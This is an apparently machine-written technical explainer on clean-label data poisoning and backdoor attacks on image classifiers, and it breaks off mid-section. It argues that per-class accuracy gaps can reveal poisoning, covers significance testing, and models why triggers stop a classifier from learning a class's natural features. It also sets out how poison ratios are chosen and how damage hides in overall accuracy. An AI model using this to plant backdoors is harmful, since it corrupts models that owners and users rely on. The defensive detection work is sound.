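# Target-Class Accuracy Gaps as a Sign of Clean-Label Poisoning

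## Clean-label poisoning and the accuracy of a single class

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples but leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the data finds nothing mislabelled. The attacker usually alters examples from one class. If enough of them are altered, the model can become worse at recognising unaltered examples of that class, and a defender who compares accuracy class by class may notice the drop.

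The models concerned are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers train a classifier on a set of labelled inputs, called the training set, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then check it on a test set of examples not used in training. Much poisoning research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten equal classes such as bird, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

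### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training set to change what the model does later. The attacker may not need inside access. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that someone could leave poisoned images on the web and wait for a data-collection program to pick them up.

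The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on all inputs, and ordinary performance figures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to output a class chosen by the attacker (the target class) whenever an input contains a certain pattern (the trigger). The attacker wants the model to behave normally on inputs without the trigger. Some attackers try to ruin accuracy on one class and spare the rest, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls a single-class attack. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, damage to a class is an unwanted side effect that can reveal the attack.

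The first well-known backdoor attack was a dirty-label attack, in which the altered examples are also given a wrong label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took photographs of stop signs, added an image of a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified about 90% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note stuck to it.

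Anyone who looks at such a training example sees a stop sign with the wrong label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* how easily a defender could find such examples. They hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000 and ranked the whole set by how badly each label fitted the predictions of a small classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images.

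Their alternative was a clean-label backdoor attack. With "bird" as the target class, the attacker slightly distorts photographs of birds, adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird". The trained model should then classify a truck with the trigger as a bird. Without the distortion, the model could recognise the birds by their natural features and would be less likely to learn the trigger. Even so, NIST notes that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones. All of those examples come from the target class, so any resulting loss of accuracy falls entirely on that class.

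The term "clean-label" also covers attacks without a trigger. Shafahi and colleagues altered correctly labelled images so that the model would misclassify one particular test image. With a single poisoned image in a dog-or-fish task, overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%, so comparing accuracy between classes would reveal little.

Despite the similar name, "clean-image" attacks are the reverse of clean-label attacks, because the attacker changes labels and leaves every image alone. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives an example in which the attacker relabels every photograph taken on a cloudy day as the target class, and the model learns that cloudy skies mean that class. The attacker is usually assumed to be a dishonest outside firm that a company has hired to label its photographs. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced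 a clean-image attack called FLIP, which changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. The backdoor worked on 99.7% of triggered images from the class under attack, and overall accuracy fell by about three points.

A clean-image attack can also lower accuracy in a class other than the target, because wrong labels take examples away from their true class. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an older label-only attack on photographs that can carry several labels. On one dataset, the model's average precision (a score for how well it ranks the right images first) was 91.8 over all classes but 74.8 on the class that had lost labels. With their own attack, the two scores were nearly equal, at 93.9 and 93.5.

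### Two ways of counting the poison

Papers report the amount of poison in two ways. If the attacker alters $m$ images, the training set holds $N$ images and the target class holds $N_t$ of them, then

$$\text{overall poison ratio} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad \text{target-class poison ratio} = \frac{m}{N_t}.$$

The target-class ratio is the overall ratio multiplied by $N/N_t$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $N_t$ is the number in the target class. When all classes are the same size, $N/N_t$ is the number of classes. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) poisoned 25 images of CIFAR-10, which is 0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images each, it poisoned 50 of 100,000 images. The overall ratio is again 0.05%, but the target-class ratio is 10%.

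*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists both ratios for its clean-label attack. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, CelebA-8 consists of faces in eight classes, and IN-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training images | Images in target class | Altered images | Overall poison ratio | Target-class poison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
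| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| CelebA-8 | 162,770 | 46,088 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.043% |
| IN-100 | 129,395 | 1,300 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% |

In the IN-100 row, the overall ratio is only 0.4%, but two in five training images of the target class carry the trigger. An attacker who alters only the target class cannot raise the overall ratio above 1%, because that class makes up just 1% of the set. The target-class ratio is therefore more informative about damage to a single class.

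### Measuring accuracy by class

Overall clean accuracy is the share of all test examples, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. For a model $f$ and $n$ test examples $x$ with true labels $y$,

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy of a class $c$, written $A_c$, is the same calculation over the test examples of that class alone. For the target class $t$ this gives target-class accuracy, $A_t$, which Zeng and colleagues write as Tar-ACC.

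Attack success rate is a separate matter. It is the share of test examples from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the attacker has added the trigger. If $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger added,

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\,[\,f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\,].$$

For attacks that work on only one source class, researchers count only images from that class. The rate can be above zero even for an unpoisoned model, since any model makes mistakes. Dey and Islam found that a model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as "cat", but only 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as "deer".

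The target-class accuracy gap compares the target class with the rest. With $k$ classes, it is the mean accuracy of the other classes minus target-class accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{c \neq t} A_c \;-\; A_t.$$

The result is in percentage points and is positive when the target class does worse.

A positive gap proves little by itself, because some classes are harder than others. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zeng and colleagues, a model trained on clean data scored 95.59% overall and 93.60% on birds. The other nine classes must therefore have averaged 95.81%, which makes a gap of 2.2 points with no poison at all. A defender needs a reference model, one of the same kind trained on data known to be clean, and then looks at the change in the gap:

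$$\Delta G = G_{\text{suspect}} - G_{\text{reference}}.$$

### How overall accuracy hides the damage

Overall accuracy is an average of the class accuracies, in which each class counts according to its share of the test set. If only the target class gets worse, its loss shrinks by that share:

$$\text{fall in } A = \beta \times \text{fall in } A_t,$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of test examples that belong to the target class. With ten equal classes, a 9-point fall in one class moves the total by 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10 this means 90 more errors among 1,000 birds, in a test set of 10,000 images. With 200 equal classes the same fall moves the total by 0.045 points. Retraining the same model can easily produce a larger difference by chance: three runs of FLIP by Dey and Islam varied by about 0.35 points around their mean.

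The calculation also works backwards, but the result is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues report overall accuracy of 70.34% for a clean IN-100 model and 69.94% for the poisoned one, and they rightly describe the two as close. But with 100 classes of equal size, a difference of 0.40 points could mean no harm to the target class or a 40-point fall in its accuracy.

The traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues shows the effect, although it used a dirty-label attack. They published accuracy on clean images for each of the three kinds of sign, with speed-limit signs as the target class, which is enough to calculate the gap and its change.

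| Model | Stop | Speed limit (target) | Warning | Reported average | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 2.05 | n/a |
| Yellow-square trigger | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 7.65 | 5.60 |
| Bomb trigger | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 13.60 | 11.55 |
| Flower trigger | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 6.80 | 4.75 |

With the flower trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 points while the reported average rose slightly. A plain mean of the three class figures would have fallen by 0.4 points, so the reported averages presumably give more weight to more common signs. With the bomb trigger, accuracy fell by 12 points in the target class but 2.9 points overall. Each result comes from a single model, so chance may account for part of the differences. Still, they suggest that a gap can also accompany a dirty-label attack, so finding one does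 not prove that an attack was clean-label.

There is a limit to what one class can cost. Even if the model gets every example of a class wrong, overall accuracy falls by no more than the class's share of the test data, provided that the other classes hold steady:

$$\Delta A_{\max} \leq \beta.$$

Dahme (2025) stated this bound in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a study of classifiers that recognise vehicles by their sound. Dahme defines $\beta$ as the class's share of the training data. Strictly, the bound depends on the class's share of the test data, but the two shares are equal if both sets have the same mix of classes.

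The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and under 3% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. This was a label-flipping attack rather than a clean-label one, because the labels were wrong and the recordings were unaltered. The trained model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, and overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack. Like accuracy, the poison ratio differs greatly between the whole dataset and the truck class. The 48 labels are 0.5% of all recordings but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set.

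If the clean model had recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by between two and three points, but the measured drop was zero. Dahme regards a two-to-three-point drop as within the normal variation between training runs, but gives no truck accuracy for the clean model, so the discrepancy is hard to explain.

Dahme concluded that a per-class check would catch the label flips and that overall accuracy would not. The same paper lists per-class checks as unable to catch a backdoor, which seems inconsistent with its own results. In its backdoor experiment, the model classified 94.9% of trucks as cars even without the trigger, and a per-class check would have shown that. The claim makes more sense for a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean examples.

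In 2022, Zeng and colleagues proposed that a victim could expose clean-label poisoning by comparing accuracy between classes. They therefore recommended that researchers report target-class accuracy alongside overall accuracy and attack success rate. They said that all the existing clean-label attacks in their experiments could be exposed this way.

The proposal does not seem to have changed general practice. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list overall clean accuracy, the change in it, and attack success rate among the common measures, but not the accuracy of single classes. Yang and colleagues (2026) still call overall accuracy and attack success rate the "two standard metrics". Research on defences also tends to neglect clean-label attacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences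 and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks.

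## How to measure the gap and separate it from chance

A defender can compute each class's accuracy from the same test that gives overall accuracy. Interpreting the results is harder, because clean models also do worse on some classes than on others, and the figures change with each retraining.

### The procedure

The defender needs test images that the attacker cannot have altered. Images held back from the suspect dataset are not good enough. Suppose poisoning has cut a model's accuracy on ordinary birds from 94% to 84%, and half of the held-back birds carry the trigger. The model will classify nearly all of those birds correctly because of the trigger, so its accuracy on the held-back birds will be about 92%, which hides most of the drop.

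With clean test images, the defender can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the test set and fill in a confusion matrix. This is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the model can output. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the number of images of class $i$ that the model assigned to class $j$.
2. Calculate each class's accuracy from its row: $A_c = M_{cc} / \sum_j M_{cj}$.
3. Calculate the gap for every class, since the defender does not know which one is the target. If $\bar{A}$ is the mean of the $k$ class accuracies, the gap for class $c$ is

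$$G_c = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(\bar{A} - A_c).$$

4. Calculate the change in each gap relative to a reference model.
5. Flag any class whose gap has grown by more than a threshold chosen in advance.

The gaps add up to zero, so a drop in one class's accuracy makes the other classes look slightly better. With ten classes, a 9-point drop in one raises that class's gap by 9 points and lowers each of the other gaps by 1 point.

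### Some classes are harder than others

The bird class had a gap of 2.2 points in Zeng and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model, and other classes can have much larger gaps. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy of all ten classes for a clean ResNet-18, the type of image-recognition network Zeng and colleagues also used, trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and for 200. In the last column below, the 200-epoch model is the reference and the 100-epoch model is the suspect.

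| Class | Accuracy, 100 epochs | Accuracy, 200 epochs | Gap, 100 epochs | Gap, 200 epochs | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 94.3 | 95.6 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Car | 96.5 | 98.1 | −4.0 | −4.3 | +0.3 |
| Bird | 89.8 | 91.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 | +0.3 |
| Cat | 83.7 | 87.7 | 10.2 | 7.2 | +3.0 |
| Deer | 93.8 | 95.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Dog | 88.6 | 89.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | −0.4 |
| Frog | 95.6 | 96.4 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
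| Horse | 95.8 | 95.8 | −3.2 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Ship | 95.0 | 96.6 | −2.3 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| Truck | 95.8 | 96.0 | −3.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

A defender who flagged every gap above 5 points would wrongly suspect poisoning in both the cat and dog classes of the 200-epoch model, which nobody had poisoned. Comparing the two models removes most of these natural differences, but the gap for cats is 3 points larger in the model with less training, even though the data are the same.

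Weaker models tend to have larger gaps. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 model that scored 91.4% on cars and 62.5% on cats, with a gap of 17.1 points for cats. The paper's training method, designed to help the harder classes, reduced that gap to 11.5 points. If a defender used the improved model as the reference for one trained in the standard way, the gap would appear to have grown by 5.6 points for cats and 4.6 points for birds, even without an attack. The reference model therefore has to match the suspect model in network type, training method and training length.

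The order of the classes seems more stable than the size of the gaps. Cats have the lowest accuracy and cars the highest in all four of these models. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) also found cats hard and cars easy, in both ordinary models and models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example.

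An attacker may also choose a class that starts out with above-average accuracy. Zeng and colleagues targeted the bullfrog class in Tiny-ImageNet. Their clean model scored 70% on bullfrogs and 64.8% overall, so the class could lose five points and still be about average. Their target in PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 public figures, scored 96.9%, compared with 93.6% overall.

### Small test sets

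Each class accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images. If the model's true accuracy on a class is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images of that class, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test images is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses this formula for the accuracy of a single trained model. At 94% accuracy, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points with 1,000 test images, 1.12 with 450, 3.36 with 50 and 4.20 with 32.

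CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, but other datasets can have far fewer. The target-class accuracies that Zeng and colleagues report mostly differ by multiples of 2 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.1 points on PubFig, which implies 50 and 32 test images in the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, one more misclassified bullfrog image therefore lowers the class's accuracy by 2 points.

The gap has a slightly larger standard error than the class accuracy because the average of the other classes is also an estimate. With ten classes of equal size and similar accuracy, the difference is about 5%. The 2.2-point gap for birds is nearly three standard errors, so birds are probably harder for that model, and the gap is probably not just due to chance in the choice of test images.

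### Differences between training runs

Training involves chance. The model starts from random internal numbers, sees the images in random order, and usually sees randomly cropped or flipped versions of them. Even rounding errors can differ, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Retesting a finished model adds almost no further variation. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* recomputed the predictions of 1,000 published CIFAR-10 models and matched the published accuracy exactly for 999 of them, with a difference of one image for the other.

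Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The formula above would give a standard deviation of 0.23 points for 10,000 test images, about 50% more than the measured value. The estimate is too high because the formula treats every image as equally likely to be misclassified, while nearly every run classifies most images correctly and only the borderline images change from run to run.

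Those borderline images behave almost like independent coin flips. Jordan gives the example of two images that 36.2% and 60.7% of the runs classified correctly. If the results were independent, 21.97% of the runs should have got both right, and 21.83% did. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, independence predicts a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

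for accuracy on $n$ test images. For Jordan's network, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. Applied to an average class with 1,000 test images, the same reasoning gives about 0.46 points.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured how much each class's accuracy varied across ten runs of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the most variable class had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, four times that of overall accuracy. Most of that difference is due to sample size, because each class has a tenth of the test set and its standard deviation should therefore be about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 100 test images, the same argument gives a factor of 10, but the standard deviation of the most variable class was 23 times that of overall accuracy, or nearly 6 points,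 even though nobody had tampered with the class.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) found even larger swings in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, where they repeated each training procedure 16 times on clean data. On CIFAR-10, with about 250 test images per class, accuracy on a single class differed by up to 12 percentage points between runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on bees ranged from 22.7% to 72.7%, but the class had only 22 test images, so this is a difference of 11 images. These are the most extreme results from many combinations of class and software version, so a typical class would vary less.

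Even with fixed random seeds, which make the random choices identical in every run, accuracy on the 21 test images of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The variation came from differences in how the software and hardware carried out the calculations.

The most misleading case for a defender is LeNet1, a very small network that Pham and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits. In one of the 16 runs, it failed almost completely on a single digit. Overall accuracy was 87.8% in the worst run and 98.6% in the best. A defender who saw only the failed run would have strong statistical evidence of real damage to one class, even though poisoning did not cause it.

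Classes with little training data need particular care. In *Fair Comparison*, Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021) trained ten models on each of five datasets with 100 to 555 classes, such as bird species or car models. Although all the trained models started from the same pretrained network, accuracy on some classes in the largest dataset differed by 35 points between two models. When the team gave some bird species fewer training images than others, accuracy for those species tended to be lower and less consistent.

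Jordan's results also suggest ways to reduce false alarms. After only 4 epochs of training, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.56 points, well above the 0.22 that independent errors would explain, so an undertrained reference model is a poor choice. Variation was also larger when the test images came from a different kind of source than the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs.

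Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and picked the quarter of fully trained models that did best on the first half. On the second half, these models were only 0.02 points better than average, so their advantage on the first half was mostly luck. This result concerns overall accuracy, but it suggests an easy way to check a flagged class, which is to test it on new images. If the class did badly only because the original test images were unlucky, most of the drop should disappear.

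### Checking many classes at once

Any class could be the target, so the defender has to test all of them. If each test on a clean model has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across ten classes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With 200 classes, it is over 99.9%, and the defender should expect about ten false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. Keeping the total at 5% means a limit of 0.5% per class with ten classes and 0.025% with 200. The correction works even if the tests are not independent, and here they are not, because the classes' gaps affect one another. To count as significant, a drop has to be 1.64 standard errors with one class, 2.58 with ten and 3.48 with 200.

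A stricter threshold makes real damage harder to detect. The table shows the smallest drop in class accuracy, from 94%, that a defender has an 80% chance of detecting (80% power). The figures are for a defender who looks only for drops and tests the two models on separate sets of $n$ images per class.

| Test images per class | One class tested | 10 classes tested | 200 classes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
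| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 450 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 17 | 27 | 36 |
| 32 | 23 | 36 | 48 |

The figures for 50 and 32 images are rough because the normal approximation behind them is poor for small samples. They are still large enough to show that this kind of check could find only severe damage on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50 test images in each of 200 classes. If the check doesn't flag a class, that is therefore weak evidence that the class is unharmed. A defender who has reason to suspect one class before testing, perhaps because a single outside contributor supplied all of its images, can use the first column.

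The accuracy figures for the clean models of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each column comes from a single model tested on 1,000 images per class. If so, the 4-point difference for cats has a p-value of 0.0053, so chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 0.5% of the time. This is just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.005 for ten classes, so the shorter training nearly produces a false alarm.

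A significant accuracy gap found on a small test set is also likely to exaggerate the real gap, because when power is low, only unusually large measured differences count as significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which a test set of 500 items has a power of only about 25%, while 2,000 items give nearly 80%. A drop found on 50 images will probably shrink on a larger test set.

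### Comparing two models on the same images

The table above treats the two models as if they were tested on different images. The defender can usually test both on the same images, and a paired test then makes better use of the results. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) recommends McNemar's test over a simple comparison of two proportions.

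The test uses only the images on which one model is right and the other is wrong. Let $b$ be the number of images in the class that only the reference model classifies correctly, and $c$ the number that only the suspect model classifies correctly. The drop in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. If the two models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, and

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

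should rarely be far from zero. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which model is better. An unpaired test nevertheless counts them as a source of uncertainty.

Suppose a reference model recognises 936 of 1,000 birds and the suspect model recognises 912. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.021, which is too high to be significant when the defender checks ten classes. The defender then compares the answers image by image and finds that the suspect model misses 42 birds that the reference model recognises, and recognises 18 that the reference model misses. This paired comparison gives $z = 24/\sqrt{60} = 3.1$ and a p-value of 0.001, which is below the Bonferroni limit.

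In Jordan's data, a standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images implies that two clean runs differ in correctness on about 4.2% of the test images. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on 10.5%. A paired test therefore needs about 2.5 times fewer images than an unpaired one to detect a small difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar reduction for language models. Across 40 pairs of models, McNemar's test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer test items than the unpaired formula, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

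With 1,000 images per class and 4.2% natural disagreement, pairing reduces the smallest detectable accuracy drop from 2.9 to about 1.9 points for one class, and from 4.2 to about 2.9 points when checking ten. Harder classes would probably have more natural disagreement and benefit less from pairing. With 50 images per class, pairing reduces the smallest detectable drop only from 17 to about 15 points for one class, because a drop that large produces far more disagreements than ordinary retraining does.

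For small classes, the defender should calculate the p-value exactly instead of using $z$. The exact test gives the probability that $b+c$ fair coin flips would produce at least $b$ heads. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) notes that the exact test is too cautious in small samples and uses a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If a model loses 8 of 50 images and gains 2, the class has dropped by 12 points. The exact p-value is 0.055 and the mid-p value is 0.033. Both are well above the limit for ten classes, and even further above the limit for 200.

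McNemar's test compares two finished models, so it cannot show whether poison or an unlucky training run made one of them worse. It would flag the failed LeNet1 run, for example. If the defender has the resources, the best safeguard is to train several models on the suspect data and several on the clean data. Damage should appear in most of the suspect models if the data caused it, but not if it came from an unlucky run.

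### With and without a reference model

A defender with several matched reference models can draw the strongest conclusions, because the threshold can then come from the measured variation in each class. Suppose ten reference models have a standard deviation of 0.7 points in a CIFAR-10 class. If the results follow a normal distribution, the suspect model would have to score about 2.4 points below their average to pass the limit for ten classes. For the most variable CIFAR-100 class of Zhuang and colleagues, the threshold would be about 29 points, using the limit for 100 classes.

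The assumption of a normal distribution is questionable. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments 100 times each and found that the results were often not normally distributed, though the problem was worse in forecasting than in image classification. They studied overall performance, but there is no obvious reason to expect accuracy on single classes to be closer to normal. The assumption matters most for extreme results, on which a Bonferroni threshold depends. A defender could avoid it by flagging a class only if it scores lower than in every reference model. But keeping the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% per class would take 199 reference models. With 200 classes, keeping the overall chance to 5% would mean a limit of 0.025% per class, which would take 3,999.

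Clean data for the reference models may also be hard to get, since a defender with a large trusted dataset would have little reason to use the suspect one. Training on a smaller trusted set lowers accuracy. When Jordan removed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy fell from 94.4% to about 87.5%. Harder classes may lose more accuracy than easier ones, which would make their reference gaps too large and could hide real damage. One solution is to train the suspect model on an equally small sample of the suspect data, though this increases variation.

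Even a convincing result from matched models shows only that something in the suspect data lowers accuracy on the class. Blurry photographs or accidental labelling mistakes could also do this, so the defender would still have to inspect the images.

With only an earlier model for comparison, the defender can tell that accuracy on a class has fallen since that model was trained. Any change in the training method or the mix of images could explain the drop, as the 3-point change for cats illustrates. The comparison also fails if the earlier data contained the same poison, because both models would have a similar gap. An earlier model is most useful when the defender has added one new batch of data and changed nothing else.

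A defender who has neither can only compare the classes with one another, which is the check Zeng and colleagues originally described. In the 200-epoch model of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, accuracy on cars could fall by 10 points and still be higher than accuracy on cats. Published results for the same dataset help somewhat, since a CIFAR-10 model that did worse on cars than on cats would be suspicious. There may be no such results for a company's private dataset, and a low score could simply mean that the class is hard.

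## The whole class poisoned: why the model fails on clean examples

Turner and colleagues found that when they poisoned every training image of one CIFAR-10 class, the model misclassified the entire class whenever the trigger was absent. Target-class accuracy was zero, so the gap equaled the average accuracy of the other nine classes, roughly 90 points. A defender could notice this gap without a reference model or a significance test. But when the same attack altered a quarter of the class or less, overall accuracy did not visibly change.

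### The label-consistent attack

Turner and colleagues first tried the simplest clean-label backdoor attack, which adds the trigger to correctly labelled images and changes nothing else. It mostly failed because the model could rely on the images' natural features. Even with 25% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate was above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

Their solution was to distort the images first, which they tried in two ways. One used an image-generating network to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier.

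The adversarial version worked better than the blended one. Turner and colleagues suggest that because a blended image is blurry and has few clear features of any class, the model can classify it with only a weak link between trigger and label. That link then fails on a sharp photograph of a truck. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn to follow the trigger despite contrary evidence. In an experiment that supports this explanation, a little random noise made the attack more effective, but a lot of noise, which hides the natural features, made it less effective.

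The team tried every class as the target and altered 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or 5,000 of its training images (0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% or 100% of the class). With only 75 altered images, the adversarial version of the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes, so the backdoor did not depend on damage to the class.

Overall accuracy was 92% with data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images) and 87% without it, except when 100% of the target class was poisoned. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry reported that overall accuracy fell by up to 10 points in that case. This is the most it can fall when a model fails on only one of ten equally sized classes.

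The papers report no target-class accuracy for the lower ratios, and overall accuracy could have hidden a moderate fall in one class. They also include no tests at ratios between 25% and 100%, so they do not show where the damage becomes serious.

### Training loss with and without the trigger

Turner and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the model relied on the trigger. They poisoned 300 images of cars, or 6% of the class, and tracked the model's loss on those images during training. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct label a higher probability.

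Poisoned images with the trigger had about the same loss as clean images, and often a much lower one. When the team removed the trigger from them, their loss was high throughout training. The model was therefore classifying these images mainly by the trigger and had not learned to recognise them without it.

Some of the high loss may be due to the perturbations, which were designed to make the images hard to classify. The experiment also used a poisoning ratio at which overall accuracy was normal. It shows that the model learned little from the natural features of 300 poisoned cars while it could still learn from the other 4,700. When 100% of the class is poisoned, the model has no clean cars to learn from.

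### A worked model with two features

A very small classifier is enough to show why a poisoned image contributes so little. Suppose that it only has to decide whether an image shows a bird, and that it uses two features. The natural feature $x_n$ is 1 for every bird and 0 for everything else. The trigger feature $x_t$ is $s$ if the trigger is present and 0 if not, where $s$ measures how strong the trigger is compared with the natural feature. The predicted probability of "bird" is

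$$p = \sigma(w_n x_n + w_t x_t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where training adjusts the weights $w_n$ and $w_t$. For an image labelled "bird", the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_n} = -(1-p)\,x_n, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = -(1-p)\,x_t.$$

Each training step raises a weight in proportion to $1-p$, the probability the model still assigns to the wrong answer. Once the model is nearly certain of an image's label, that image hardly changes either weight, regardless of which feature produced the certainty.

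Now suppose that every bird has a trigger of strength $s = 3$ and that both weights start at zero. Each step raises $w_t$ three times as much as $w_n$, so $w_t = 3w_n$ throughout, and a poisoned bird's total score is $w_n + 3w_t = 10w_n$. The model is 99% confident when the score reaches 4.6. At that point $w_n$ is only 0.46, and the trigger supplies the other nine tenths of the score. A clean bird scores 0.46, which gives a probability of 61%, compared with 50% before training. In general, if training stops at a score of $S$,

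$$w_n = \frac{S}{1+s^2},$$

so a stronger trigger leaves a smaller weight on the natural feature.

More training would raise $w_n$, but extremely slowly. To be 99% confident about a clean bird, the model would need a score of 46 on poisoned birds, at which $1-p$ is about $10^{-20}$. With a constant step size, reaching that score would take nearly $10^{18}$ times as long as reaching 99% confidence on poisoned birds.

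In this two-class model, 61% is still enough for the right answer. A CIFAR-10 model has nine other classes, all trained on clean images, and a bird image with a weak score for "bird" can easily score higher for "plane" or "deer". This would explain the total failure that Turner and colleagues saw.

### How many images remain useful

At the point where the model is 99% confident about poisoned birds, $1-p$ is 0.01 for a poisoned bird and 0.39 for a clean one. If the training set also contained clean birds, each would change $w_n$ about 39 times as much as a poisoned bird. Let $\alpha$ be the target-class poison ratio and $N_t$ the number of training images in the class. The total push on the natural weight is proportional to

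$$N_t\left[\alpha(1-p_{\text{poisoned}}) + (1-\alpha)(1-p_{\text{clean}})\right].$$

When the trigger has brought $p_{\text{poisoned}}$ close to 1, the first term almost disappears, leaving the contribution of the $(1-\alpha)N_t$ clean images. The model therefore learns the natural features of the class almost entirely from those images.

| Target-class poison ratio | Clean images left out of 5,000 |
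|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 70% | 1,500 |
| 25% | 3,750 |
| 6% | 4,700 |
| 0.5% | 4,975 |

The 70% row matches the ratio in a later retest of the attack.

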